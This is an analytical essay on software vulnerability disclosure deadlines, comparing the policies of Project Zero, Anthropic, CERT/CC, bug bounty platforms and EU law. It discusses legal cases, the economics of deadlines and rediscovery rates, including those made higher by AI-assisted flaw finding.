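Project Zero will still sometimes allow more time for flaws in hardware. Before Full X, it rarely extended deadlines, doing so for 10 of 2,103. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processor design that let a program read data it should not be able to access. The team published those after 216 days. Four of the other extensions were for flaws that attackers were already using, and the team extended the deadline from seven days to between 23 and 101 days.

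Vendors sometimes reply that a report is wrong, or that they can't or won't fix the flaw. Under its July 2025 rules, Project Zero then published the details at once, marked "WontFix", along with its own assessment of the vendor's answer. The team argued that vendors can't reasonably ask for secrecy about something they don't consider a security flaw. Vendors that dismissed reports too casually would regret it, and the team says vendors began to examine its reports more carefully.

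The reasoning works well for a vendor that says its payroll login is working as intended. It is less convincing for a vendor that admits the flaw but can't fix it, perhaps because it no longer has the staff who understood the code. Publication then helps attackers and may leave the employers no remedy except to stop using the software, though they might still prefer to know about the flaw. Refusal is not one of the three exceptions to Full X, so a flaw that a vendor refuses to fix may now have to wait for the ordinary date unless the vendor agrees to earlier publication.

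Vendors also need to know what happens to flaws already under embargo when a deadline gets shorter. Press accounts of Full X give the dates on which X changes but not the effect on open reports. The deadline most likely depends on the date of the report, because Project Zero states the deadline in its first message to the vendor and handled the change in 2020 that way. If so, a flaw reported on 1 February 2027 will become public on 2 May, and one reported the next day on 3 April. If the new length also applied to open reports, a vendor told in December that it had 90 days would lose 30 of them.

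Losing the extra 30 days raises a similar question for reports made under the old rule. On 30 October 2026, two weeks before it announced Full X, Project Zero reported nine flaws to Apple with a deadline of 28 January 2027. If Apple released its patches on the last day, the team would keep the details private until 27 February under the old rule but publish them immediately under Full 90.

### How other deadlines compare

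Other organisations have chosen quite different periods. Project Zero and Anthropic set deadlines for flaws they find themselves. The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. CERT/CC passes on other people's reports. GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux, sets a deadline for flaws in its own code.

| Organisation | Usual deadline | Main variations |
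|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw; occasional extensions for hardware |
| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw; longer by agreement where a fix is hard to deploy or requires a change to a technical standard |
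| Zero Day Initiative, as of August 2022 | 120 days | 30, 60 or 90 days if an earlier patch failed |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Earlier or later in unusual cases, such as active attacks |
| GNOME, for reports from 1 August 2026 | 30 days | Earlier if GNOME fixes the flaw first |
| OpenAI, as of June 2025 | None by default | OpenAI may publish if it sees a public interest in doing so |

The Zero Day Initiative added its shorter deadlines because vendors were releasing patches that didn't work. TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022) quotes the programme's communications manager, Dustin Childs, complaining that it had been "buying bugs multiple times". Vendors now get 30 days if the failed patch left a critical flaw that attackers are likely to exploit, 60 if the patch gives some protection against a serious flaw, and 90 for less severe cases. If a vendor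 doesn't respond, the programme can publish 15 business days after first trying to make contact. A researcher who sells a flaw to the programme also sells control over its disclosure, including the date.

OpenAI and Anthropic both expected AI to find many more flaws, but they drew opposite conclusions about deadlines. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI left its timetable open because it expected its models to find more complex flaws, which might take longer to repair. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that a flaw found with one model is increasingly likely to be found with another, so it can't expect the flaw to stay private for months. OpenAI wrote its policy 17 months earlier and didn't discuss rediscovery in the announcement. Because the policy has no deadline, it is close to the older practice that Google's researchers gave up, although OpenAI has kept the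 right to publish.

Anthropic's 30-day deadline is less strict than it looks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) describes serious flaws that the company reported to maintainers, the people who look after the code, more than 90 days ago and still hasn't disclosed, despite its own 90-day deadline. Anthropic is giving those maintainers another 30 days. The new deadlines also don't cover flaws that its AI tools find and no human has checked.

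Anthropic has also kept a delay between the patch and the full technical details, while Project Zero has abolished its own. If a vendor patches a serious flaw on day 20, Anthropic will wait until day 50 to release the full details, whereas Project Zero would release them on day 30 under Full 30. Anthropic can therefore publish the details of a patched flaw later than Project Zero, even though it reaches a 30-day deadline a year earlier.

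GNOME's deadline is unusual because the people who must fix the flaws impose it on themselves. Michael Catanzaro, who tracks GNOME's security reports, found that maintainers either fixed a valid flaw within a few weeks or left it unfixed until it became public at the deadline, so the second and third months made little difference. He said that 30 days would probably have suited the project better even without the recent flood of AI-generated reports, according to Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window* (2026).

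The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, have gone further. They normally keep a flaw private for no more than seven days, and they tell people who report flaws to treat any found with AI as already public. According to It's FOSS's *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, they treat these flaws as public because several researchers tend to find the same one within a single day. The person reporting the flaw sends the fix to a public mailing list and privately gives the maintainers the code that triggers it. Catanzaro thought immediate disclosure was too harsh for GNOME, whose maintainers might feel they had to rush a fix.

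### Should a worse flaw have a shorter deadline?

Anthropic and the Zero Day Initiative base some deadlines on a flaw's severity. Project Zero refuses to, arguing that severity affects how much damage attackers can do but not how likely they are to find the flaw.

The claim about likelihood is probably too strong, because attackers choose where to look and have more reason to search for flaws that would let them take over a phone than for ones that would only crash an app. Project Zero would still have a good case for a uniform deadline without that claim. Suppose one flaw would do ten times as much damage as another. Keeping it secret for an extra month is then ten times as harmful if an attacker finds it in that month, and so is publishing it before the patch is ready. If nothing else differs, the date that best balances the two risks is the same for both flaws.

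A vendor with two engineers and twenty reports may be unable to meet the same deadline for all of them. A longer deadline for minor flaws would let it fix the dangerous ones first. Vendors told Project Zero that a harsh uniform deadline could make them fix the flaws it reported before worse ones reported by others. Grading deadlines by severity would solve only part of this problem, because a finder can set deadlines only for her own reports.

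Someone must also decide how severe each flaw is. The vendor knows its own product best, but it benefits from a low rating if that brings more time. Anthropic said in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, last updated in March 2026, that it would generally accept the maintainer's view when the two disagreed. This rarely affected the disclosure date then, because the usual deadline was 90 days for any flaw. From January 2027, a maintainer who persuades Anthropic that a flaw is of medium rather than high severity will apparently gain 15 days. Project Zero's rule gives the vendor no extra time for a lower rating.

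Each organisation's rule may suit the flaws it reports. Project Zero says it reports only flaws of substantial severity with a demonstrated effect on security, so a uniform deadline ignores fairly small differences between them. Anthropic's policy also covers lesser flaws, and a maintainer who receives a long list of them needs to know which to fix first.

### What gives the finder the right to publish

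A finder with no contract doesn't need permission to describe a flaw, just as a mechanic doesn't need a carmaker's permission to say that its cars' brakes fail. But some of what she did to find the flaw may have been unlawful, and she may have agreed to terms she has forgotten.

One researcher might install a payroll program on her own computer and discover that it skips the password check. Another might exploit the same flaw on an employer's live website and see a stranger's payslip. Both could send the vendor identical reports, but the second researcher has entered someone else's system without permission and may have committed a crime. Even the first has probably accepted a licence, and some licences forbid users to take the software apart. People who test AI models through an account with the developer also accept terms.

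Michael Lynn's case in 2005 shows how much such agreements can matter. Lynn worked for Internet Security Systems and was due to speak at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas about Cisco routers, which direct much of the internet's traffic. Many engineers believed that an attacker could crash a Cisco router but not take control of it. Lynn had worked out how to take control using a flaw that Cisco had already patched.

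Lynn's employer and Cisco agreed to cancel the talk, and people working for Cisco tore his slides out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. The two companies sued him and the conference organisers the same day, claiming among other things that he had misused Cisco's code and broken his duty of confidentiality to his employer. The next day he settled and accepted a permanent court order not to spread the material further.

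Lynn was in a weaker position than a finder who has signed nothing, because he had learned about the flaw through his job. A 90-day deadline would not have helped him, because Cisco already had a patch and the companies objected to his explaining how much harm the flaw could do on routers whose owners had not installed it. Those owners had good reason to listen, since some had presumably put off updating because they thought the worst outcome was a crash. The lawsuit came too late to stop the talk, but it stopped Lynn from giving it again.

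The Boston transit case is closer to the usual situation of an uninvited finder. In August 2008 three students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to describe weaknesses in the city's subway tickets at the DEF CON hacker conference. The transit authority sued two days before the talk. A federal judge then ordered the students not to reveal anything that would help people travel without paying, and they cancelled the talk.

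The authority based its request mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the chief American law against hacking. Ten days later, after the conference had ended, a different judge let the order lapse. He thought the law was probably meant for people who send harmful code or commands to a computer, and did not cover a talk to an audience. The order had done little to keep the findings secret, because the organisers had already handed out the slides on disc and the authority had put the students' confidential report in the public court file.

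The authority did have a reasonable complaint about timing. It had learned of the talk only shortly beforehand and told the court it needed about five months to fix the problem. A finder who gives 90 days' notice is much harder to portray as reckless, so a deadline gives her some protection and also puts pressure on the vendor. But it also gives a vendor that objects three months to go to court.

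In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, take care to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn mainly to make that type of product or service, or its users, safer. The policy does not protect people who look for flaws to extort money from the owner, even if they call it research.

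The policy makes it much less likely that a careful researcher in the United States will face federal charges. Companies can still sue, and the policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or foreign governments. The department can also withdraw it without Congress. The policy wouldn't have helped Lynn or the Boston students, because private companies sued him and a state transit authority sued them. If a vendor sues over Project Zero's 90-day deadline, Google can pay for lawyers. A student who sets the same deadline may have the same right to publish, but she has to decide whether she can afford to defend it in court.

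## Arrangements that divide control over the findings

A student who can't afford a lawsuit has options besides publishing on her own. She can report the flaw through a bug bounty, a vendor's standing offer to pay for reports of flaws on its own terms, or ask an independent coordinator to deal with the vendor for her. In some cases, European law also requires the vendor to tell a public authority about the flaw, even if the finder objects.

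People who favour these arrangements think neither the client nor the finder should decide alone, because each has interests that can distort the decision. The payroll vendor wants to avoid expense and embarrassment. The researcher may want credit while her discovery is still news, and she probably doesn't know how long four hundred employers need to test an update. Those employers have the most at stake but no say in when the flaw is disclosed. Whether a shared arrangement serves them better depends on who receives the finding, who can delay its publication and who can publish it over the others' objections.

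### Bug bounties

Bounty hunters volunteer, as uninvited researchers do, but they accept the vendor's terms like hired testers. The vendor lists the systems they may attack and often offers safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within its rules. Many vendors run their bounties through commercial platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which receive the reports and set default rules on publication that vendors can replace with their own.

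On HackerOne, the vendor sees the report immediately, and either side can ask to publish it after the vendor closes it. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, revised in July 2026, give the vendor a choice of three settings. By default, a report the vendor has marked "resolved" becomes public within 30 days unless someone objects. Under "mutual agreement", it becomes public only if the vendor approves, and the "disabled" setting rules out publication.

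The revision also narrowed the finder's right to publish without the vendor's consent. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines*, in force from 2019, she could publish if 180 days passed and the vendor was "unable or unwilling" to give her a timetable. *The Disclosure Gap* (binreaper, 2026), a blogger's comparison of the platforms, called this the only explicit right of this kind on any major platform. The finder now has that right only if the vendor ignores a formal request for 180 days, she sends a reminder at least every 30 days, and the programme's own policy doesn't forbid publication.

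A vendor can therefore keep a finding private indefinitely by answering "no". It may not need to answer at all, because the finder can make a formal request only about a closed report, and the 180 days apparently don't start while the vendor leaves the report open. But the change may matter less than it seems, because a programme's own policy could override the 2019 rules too.

Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* give the finder less. They make every submission the vendor's confidential information unless the programme's brief provides otherwise. They also transfer the finder's rights in the results to Bugcrowd, whereas the British penetration tester kept the copyright in her report. The restrictions cover duplicates and flaws outside the programme's scope, so a researcher who reports the payroll flaw an hour after someone else can't publish it, even though she earns nothing for it.

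For new public programmes, Bugcrowd recommends "coordinated disclosure", under which the finder may publish after the vendor has fixed the flaw and both have agreed on the date and the amount of detail. Unlike coordinated disclosure with a deadline, this lets a vendor withhold permission to publish indefinitely by never fixing the flaw.

A bounty platform can keep a disclosure deadline. According to Federacy's *What is a Disclosure Policy?*, the platform's default policy lets a finder publish once the vendor has fixed the flaw and given permission, or 90 days after she submits the report, whichever comes first.

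| Platform and setting | If the vendor refuses publication | If the vendor never answers |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, default | Stays private | Public within 30 days if the vendor has marked the report resolved |
| HackerOne, mutual agreement | Stays private | Finder may publish after 180 days and regular reminders, unless the programme forbids it |
| HackerOne, disabled | Stays private | Stays private |
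| Bugcrowd, coordinated disclosure | Stays private | Stays private |
| Bugcrowd, nondisclosure | Stays private | Stays private |
| Federacy, default | Finder may publish after 90 days | Finder may publish after 90 days |

Private programmes, which admit only researchers the vendor or platform has invited, are stricter. HackerOne imposes nondisclosure by default and advises anyone who intends to publish not to join. Bugcrowd forbids researchers to reveal that a private programme exists. In 2020, Bugcrowd told the trade publication CSO that 90% of its bounty programmes were private, so its recommended policy for public programmes covered only about 10% of them.

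### Do bounties buy silence?

CSO reported that some researchers thought the platforms had become places where companies bought their silence. One of these researchers, Jonathan Leitschuh, had found a serious flaw in the Mac version of Zoom's video-calling program. Zoom offered him a bounty through Bugcrowd if he signed a nondisclosure agreement. He turned down the money, gave Zoom 90 days to release a patch, and published his findings when it missed the deadline. Zoom fixed the flaw after the bad publicity.

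Leitschuh could refuse because he had another way to report the flaw, but PayPal left researchers with less choice. According to CSO, PayPal's website directed everyone who found a flaw to a private HackerOne programme, whose terms banned publication without PayPal's written approval. PayPal denied safe harbour to anyone who reported by another route, so a researcher who wanted protection from a lawsuit had to accept those terms even if she didn't want a bounty.

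Katie Moussouris, who had announced Microsoft's disclosure policy in 2010 and later worked for HackerOne, called the platforms' effect on disclosure a "perversion". She had co-written the international standard on disclosure, and argued that compulsory nondisclosure defeats one of the standard's purposes, getting guidance to the people a flaw affects. By then she ran a consultancy that advised companies on bounties, but she still stood to profit if HackerOne successfully went public.

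Critics mainly worry that a vendor will collect reports without acting on them. *If your bug bounty program is private why do you have it* (Palant, 2018) describes companies that would not take developers off new features to work on security. They fixed perhaps five severe flaws a year, left the rest and kept the programme private because a public one would embarrass them. This is one researcher's impression, but it fits the incentives that Project Zero described. *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (Schneier, 2025) also argues that private reporting remains a good idea only as long as there is a threat of full disclosure, which a nondisclosure agreement removes.

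Bugcrowd's standard terms require a finder to keep quiet whether or not she is paid. She earns a reward only if her report leads the vendor to change its code or settings.

The platforms reply that private programmes bring in companies that would otherwise accept no outside reports. HackerOne's co-founder Alex Rice told CSO that accepting reports from the public was technically simple but politically difficult for many companies, and that a private bounty let them begin with a few researchers. He also said that HackerOne would drop customers who threatened researchers unreasonably. The online-voting company Voatz had just become the first customer it dropped.

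In an undated defence of its defaults, Bugcrowd called itself "pro-disclosure" and said it tries to talk customers out of nondisclosure on public programmes but will support those who insist. It offers nondisclosure because companies expect penetration tests to be private and because publication can harm some systems even after a flaw is fixed.

As with hired testing, this defence applies better to one company's own network than to a product, such as Zoom, that millions of people use. It also doesn't justify permanent silence. A nervous company could begin with ten invited researchers and still let them publish after a year.

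### When Uber paid for silence

In October 2016, hackers got into a private account where Uber stored code. They found login keys there and used them to download the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. In total, they took 57 million customer and driver records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber's Former Security Chief Convicted of 2016 Data Breach Cover-Up*.

The new breach came while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, was already investigating a similar breach at Uber from 2014. Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, had testified to the FTC about how the company encrypted its data. The new breach showed that some of the data was unencrypted. Uber had a duty to tell the FTC, as Sullivan's lawyers later conceded.

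Sullivan and his staff instead tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty. In return, the hackers promised to delete the data and signed a nondisclosure agreement that presented the theft as research and left out that they had downloaded anything. According to Courthouse News, a prosecutor later told the appeal judges that Sullivan had made the programme private and raised its maximum payment from $10,000 to fit the deal. Sullivan's lawyer replied, "There is no bug bounty purity test." When a judge pointed out that the programme had originally ruled out using information found with such keys, the lawyer said Uber was entitled to authorise it afterwards.

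Uber kept the breach secret for over a year. When its new chief executive discovered what had happened, he fired Sullivan and told the public. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing a felony one knows about.

On appeal, Sullivan argued that the agreement had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, rejected this argument in March 2025. McKeown (2025) wrote for the court in *USA v. Sullivan* that access must be authorised when it occurs, and that a later non-disclosure agreement could not make the hackers' conduct lawful.

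The court also thought that Sullivan's theory would harm honest researchers, because a company that could grant permission retroactively could also withdraw it retroactively, and a researcher who had followed the rules might then become a criminal. Extortionists could also steal data and demand that the company rewrite its bounty terms to excuse them. The court did not decide whether a bounty can authorise access in advance, which is what most bounty hunters rely on. In June 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Sullivan's case (Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026).

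The ruling doesn't prohibit nondisclosure agreements in bounties. A researcher who proves the payroll flaw on her own test account and accepts money to keep quiet conceals no crime, because nobody has stolen anything. In Uber's case, the hackers had taken personal data, the agreement misdescribed what they did, and a regulator was asking about that same subject. But because Uber paid them through a private bounty, its customers and drivers couldn't tell the payment from an ordinary reward. A company could write confidentiality terms that expressly allow the finder to tell a regulator about stolen data. This would protect the bounty's legitimate uses without helping another security chief conceal a data theft.

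### Coordinators

A finder who doesn't trust the vendor can take the flaw to a coordinator. CERT/CC, the oldest coordinator, first decides whether to accept the report. CERT/CC says that if it accepts, it contacts the vendor and plans to publish after its usual 45 days or on another date negotiated with the finder. It can help a vendor that answers develop and test a patch. If the vendor doesn't answer, CERT/CC sends a reminder and then publishes.

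The vendor can ask for more time but has no veto. The finder also gives up some control, since the coordinator may agree to a later date than she wanted, but she gains some distance from the vendor. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* says a finder who fears retaliation can use a coordinator as a neutral third party or as a relay that passes on the report without her name. This would suit the student well, although anonymity can't make breaking into an employer's live payroll system lawful. CERT/CC also advises finders to consider the legal effect of any nondisclosure agreement before they report, because a bounty's terms may already bar them from taking the report elsewhere.

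A coordinator is most useful when many vendors share a flaw. Suppose the payroll vendor copied its login page from a free software library that thirty other companies also use. If the researcher tells only the payroll vendor, its patch will show attackers how to break into the other thirty products. A coordinator can tell all the vendors and hold them to one date. When the library's maintainers don't reply, CERT/CC tries to warn the companies that build on their code before it publishes.

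The researcher Mathy Vanhoef faced this problem in 2017, when he found a flaw in the standard that protected almost all Wi-Fi connections. He told several vendors in July, realised from their answers how many products were affected, and asked CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC sent a broad notice to vendors on 28 August, and the flaw became public 49 days later, on 16 October. Vanhoef had told the developers of the operating system OpenBSD early. They thought the embargo was too long and, with his reluctant consent, released their patch weeks before the others. He said afterwards that he would tell them later next time, because attackers could have worked out the flaw from the patch.

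Each additional vendor that a coordinator warns makes a leak or an early patch more likely, so the coordinator has to choose between warning more companies and keeping the flaw secret. It also can't warn companies it doesn't know about, a problem CERT/CC had with machine-learning classifiers.

Not every finder gets help, because CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* reserves the centre's right to decline valid reports that are minor or that it lacks the staff to handle. After publication, the centre has no further power over a vendor that still won't fix the product.

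### Banks that report to their supervisors

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires some banks and other financial firms to undergo penetration tests whose results they don't fully control, and financial supervisors can order repairs. Authorities select the firms whose failure would do the most damage, and each must be tested at least every three years. In these threat-led penetration tests, the testers imitate the attackers most likely to target the firm. They attack live systems, and only a small team inside the firm knows that a test is under way.

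Under rules the European Commission adopted in 2025, the attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers then have four weeks to write their report for the bank, and the bank's defenders have ten weeks from the end of the attack to write their own. Once the authority has checked that both reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary of the relevant findings and a repair plan. The authority then issues an attestation that the test followed the rules, so that authorities in other countries don't require another test.

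The bank can't hide a bad result the way the lawyers in the American interviews did, because the authority expects a report whatever the testers find. The public will normally learn nothing, because DORA doesn't require the bank to publish its findings and binds the authority's staff to professional secrecy. A customer wouldn't learn much from the attestation either, since a bank can follow every rule of the test and still perform badly.

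Secrecy is easier to defend for banks than it was for voting machines, because customers can't repair a bank's network and the supervisor can insist that the bank does. Customers do have to trust the supervisor, much as American voters had to trust the laboratories. But unlike the laboratories, the supervisor doesn't depend on the company being tested to choose it for the next test.

### What vendors must tell governments

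The Cyber Resilience Act, another European law, applies to companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU. Since 11 September 2026 (*Policy Pulse*, 2026), it has required vendors to report when they learn that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security.

For an exploited flaw, the vendor must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a patch or other remedy becomes available. The vendor files all three on a shared platform, which delivers them to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team passes them to its counterparts in countries where the product is sold, but can delay this for security reasons, for example while the vendor and a finder are still coordinating disclosure.

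The vendor must tell affected users, and sometimes all users, about these flaws and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. If the vendor is slow to do so, the national team can tell users itself.

If thieves were already using the payroll flaw to redirect wages, the vendor would have a day to warn the authorities and would also have to tell its customers. But it would have no duty to report a flaw that only the researcher had found, even after ignoring her for 89 days. The Act therefore does little to replace a disclosure deadline. From December 2027 it will also require vendors to fix flaws without delay and publish information about them once fixed, but it sets no fixed deadline for ordinary repairs.

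### The risk of a government store

In October 2023, while EU institutions were negotiating the Act, more than fifty security specialists objected to the 24-hour rule in an open letter. They warned that dozens of agencies would hold a current list of products with unfixed flaws, which hackers would try to steal and intelligence services might use for spying. They wanted vendors to report only after a remedy was available. The final law kept the 24-hour limit but allowed the first agency to receive a report to withhold details from the others.

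Governments have lost such secrets before. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a US National Security Agency tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but in May attackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, which locked computers in British hospitals and many other organisations. The agency had kept a working attack tool for its own use, whereas a vendor's early warning can be a brief notice without attack code. A thief would gain less from such a notice but could still learn which product to examine.

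Private databases of unrepaired flaws get breached as well. Hackers broke into Microsoft's in 2013, and the public found out only when Reuters reported it four years later. Vendors and bounty platforms will hold lists of such flaws whatever the law requires. A government platform adds another target, and a more attractive one if it covers many vendors.

Misuse is harder to rule out, because an intelligence service that uses a report has good reason to hide the fact. Since 2021, China has required vendors to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, whether or not anyone is exploiting them. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concluded in 2023 that the ministry shared reports with bodies that work with Chinese intelligence. The European rule gives spies less to collect because it covers only flaws that attackers are already using. It also requires vendors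 to warn users, which makes those flaws less useful for spying.

The narrower rule also leaves authorities unaware of most flaws that researchers find and vendors neglect. A separate EU law on network security lets researchers report such flaws to a national response team, anonymously if they wish. The team can then contact the vendor and negotiate a disclosure date, but the law doesn't require the team to publish after 90 days or by any other deadline.

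## Whether deadlines get flaws fixed sooner, and at what risk

A national response team can press a vendor to hurry without setting a date when the flaw will become public, fixed or not. Supporters and opponents of such deadlines would each be right about some vendors. Supporters think vendors act because of the deadline. Opponents think it mostly helps attackers, because a vendor either would have fixed the flaw anyway or could not have fixed it in time.

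### What a deadline changes for the vendor

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body, such as CERT/CC, that decides how long a vendor has before a flaw becomes public, and a vendor that decides when to release its patch. A quick patch costs the vendor more, for example because it has to take engineers off other work. A slow patch leaves users exposed for longer, but the vendor bears only part of their losses, so it tends to take longer than would be best overall. Users lose more each day once attackers can read about the flaw, so a deadline makes delay more expensive for the vendor, which bears part of the extra loss.

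Suppose, using invented figures, that the vendor can repair the payroll login flaw in 30 days for $10,000 or in 180 days for $4,000. While the flaw is secret, the employers lose an average of $100 a day, because a thief may find it. If the flaw becomes public before it is fixed, they lose $500 a day until the repair. The vendor bears a quarter of their losses, perhaps by compensating them.

| | Employers' losses | Vendor's quarter | Cost of the fix | Vendor's total |
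|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline, fix on day 30 | 3 | 0.75 | 10 | 10.75 |
| No deadline, fix on day 180 | 18 | 4.5 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 90-day deadline, fix on day 30 | 3 | 0.75 | 10 | 10.75 |
| 90-day deadline, fix on day 180 | 54 | 13.5 | 4 | 17.5 |

Without a deadline, the vendor saves 2.25 by fixing the flaw slowly, and the employers lose an extra 15. With a 90-day deadline, a slow fix would mean the employers lose 0.1 a day for the first 90 days and 0.5 a day for the next 90. It would also raise the vendor's total cost to 17.5, so the vendor chooses the fast fix, and the employers lose 3 instead of 18. Because the flaw is fixed before the deadline, the finder never has to publish it unpatched.

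This works only if the vendor can speed up the repair. If the repair takes 180 days no matter how much the vendor spends, perhaps because nobody there understands the old code, the deadline raises the employers' losses from 18 to 54. A finder usually can't tell from outside whether the vendor can work faster.

On these figures, a 90-day deadline changes the behaviour only of vendors that bear between about 12% and 40% of the losses. Vendors that bear more would choose the fast fix without a deadline, and those that bear less would choose the slow fix even with one. A volunteer who gives software away may well bear less than 12%, since nobody pays for the program or can demand compensation.

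The example ignores the time employers need to install the patch, and the option of switching off remote login before the patch appears, once they know about the flaw. It also assumes that the fast patch works as well as the slow one. Arora, Telang and Xu point out that the time a vendor has can affect the quality of its patch as well as how soon it arrives.

### How vendors have responded

The best-known test of the argument is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010). They used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, which ran the Bugtraq mailing list, to compare how quickly vendors patched public flaws and those that were still secret. They estimated that publication raised the chance of a patch on any given day nearly two and a half times.

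Finders don't choose at random which flaws to publish, so published and unpublished flaws may differ in other ways. The researchers' estimate accounted for each flaw's severity and the type of vendor, but it could not account for everything. Shape of Code (2016), a blog, replotted data the researchers had released for 2001 to 2003 and questioned the popular belief that publicity makes vendors faster. The estimate also describes what vendors did after a flaw became public, whereas a deadline should make them act before then. A vendor that hurries after publication would presumably prefer to finish before it, but that is an inference from the study rather than its main result.

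Google Project Zero reports 95 unpatched flaws out of 2,131 over its whole history to July 2025. In the period from February 2015, when the 14-day grace period began, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within the 90-day deadline and another 238 within the grace period. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch.

Vendors improved less over time than these totals suggest. Subtracting the later figures from the full count shows that before the grace period was introduced, vendors missed the deadline for 35 of 204 flaws, or about 17%. Afterwards they still took more than 90 days to fix about 15% of flaws, but the grace period covered most of those. Project Zero has now abolished the grace period. If vendors behaved as they did before, the team would publish roughly one flaw in six or seven without a patch under a 90-day deadline. The share may be lower, because some vendors probably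 could have met the deadline but used the extra two weeks because they were allowed to.

The count also seems to exclude flaws that vendors refused to fix, since it covers only reports marked "New" or "Fixed". A high rate of fixes within the deadline doesn't prove that the deadline caused them. Google's researchers never reported similar flaws at the same time without a deadline, so the rate can only be compared with earlier years, when many fixes took over six months. Project Zero also reports that one unnamed vendor responded 40% faster to flaws in the same product over seven years, and that another, also unnamed, doubled the frequency of its security updates. Both could have improved for reasons other than the deadline.

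Even so, the deadlines could be worthwhile if they sped up only a small share of the fixes. In the payroll example, a deadline reduces harm to users by 15 when it makes a vendor hurry and increases it by 36 when the vendor can't patch in time. On those figures, to make up for the 60 flaws published unpatched since 2015, the deadlines would need to have sped up 144 of the other 1,867 fixes, or about 8%. The real figures are unknown, but Project Zero says that a late patch usually arrives soon after the deadline, not 90 days later as in the example, which would reduce the harm from each missed deadline.

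A press release carried by TMCnet (2020) reports contrary evidence. Kenna Security, a security company, and the Cyentia Institute analysed 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. They concluded that releasing exploit code before a patch exists "does not create a sense of urgency among companies to fix the problem". This is evidence against publishing exploit code early, but weaker evidence about deadlines, because the research concerned corporate networks, where the usual job is to install patches rather than write them. A finder can also hold a vendor to a deadline without releasing exploit code.

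### What attackers gain from an unpatched flaw

Project Zero has maintained that publishing a few unpatched flaws makes no meaningful short-term difference to what attackers can do. Its reports usually describe only one link in an exploit chain, the series of flaws an attacker needs to take over a modern phone or browser. An attacker skilled enough to supply the other links could usually have found a substitute for the missing one. Publication also makes defenders more watchful, so anyone who uses the flaw is more likely to get caught. The team says it has seen no substantial difference in how often opportunists reuse flaws published at the deadline and those published after a patch.

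The argument is fairly good for the flaws Project Zero looks for, but weak for the payroll login. A thief can exploit that flaw without chaining it to others, using only an employee's email address and a request that omits the password field. Project Zero says that attackers who wait for public reports prefer flaws like this because they take little extra work to exploit.

AI has weakened the argument for the harder flaws too. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes an experiment by Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare. He downloaded the changes in several security patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, and used a language model to help him write a working exploit. This took half an hour, and he said it used to take experienced people days. Anand is experienced himself and React's code is public, so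 other cases may take longer. But if a model can help write an exploit from a patch, it can presumably do so from a detailed report, which contains more information.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Losses during an embargo come mainly from rediscovery, when someone else, possibly an attacker, finds the flaw independently. Two 2017 studies tried to measure how often this happens.

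In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined records of more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They estimated that two or more people independently find 15% to 20% of such flaws within a year. For Android, the share was 13.9% within 60 days and 20% within 90. If those rates held, shortening a disclosure deadline from 90 days to 60 would mean that about six fewer flaws in every hundred were found again while still secret.

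Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart reached a much lower figure in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They studied a private group's collection of about 200 exploits for secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws within a year, or about 1.4% within 90 days if discoveries are spread evenly.

The two estimates differ partly because the studies covered different kinds of flaws. Researchers constantly look for flaws in Chrome and Android, often for a bounty, and many look in the same places. A group that collects exploits for later use will prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. Project Zero's flaws could resemble either kind. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and told nobody, so both estimates may be too low for setting a deadline.

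AI models now let many people search the same code with similar tools. In April 2026, according to The Decoder, Anand reported a flaw that let shoppers place orders at an online store without paying, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He asked how many others had found it and kept quiet, which nobody knows. The vendor had also left this serious flaw open for six weeks while the reports came in, a delay of the sort that deadlines are meant to prevent.

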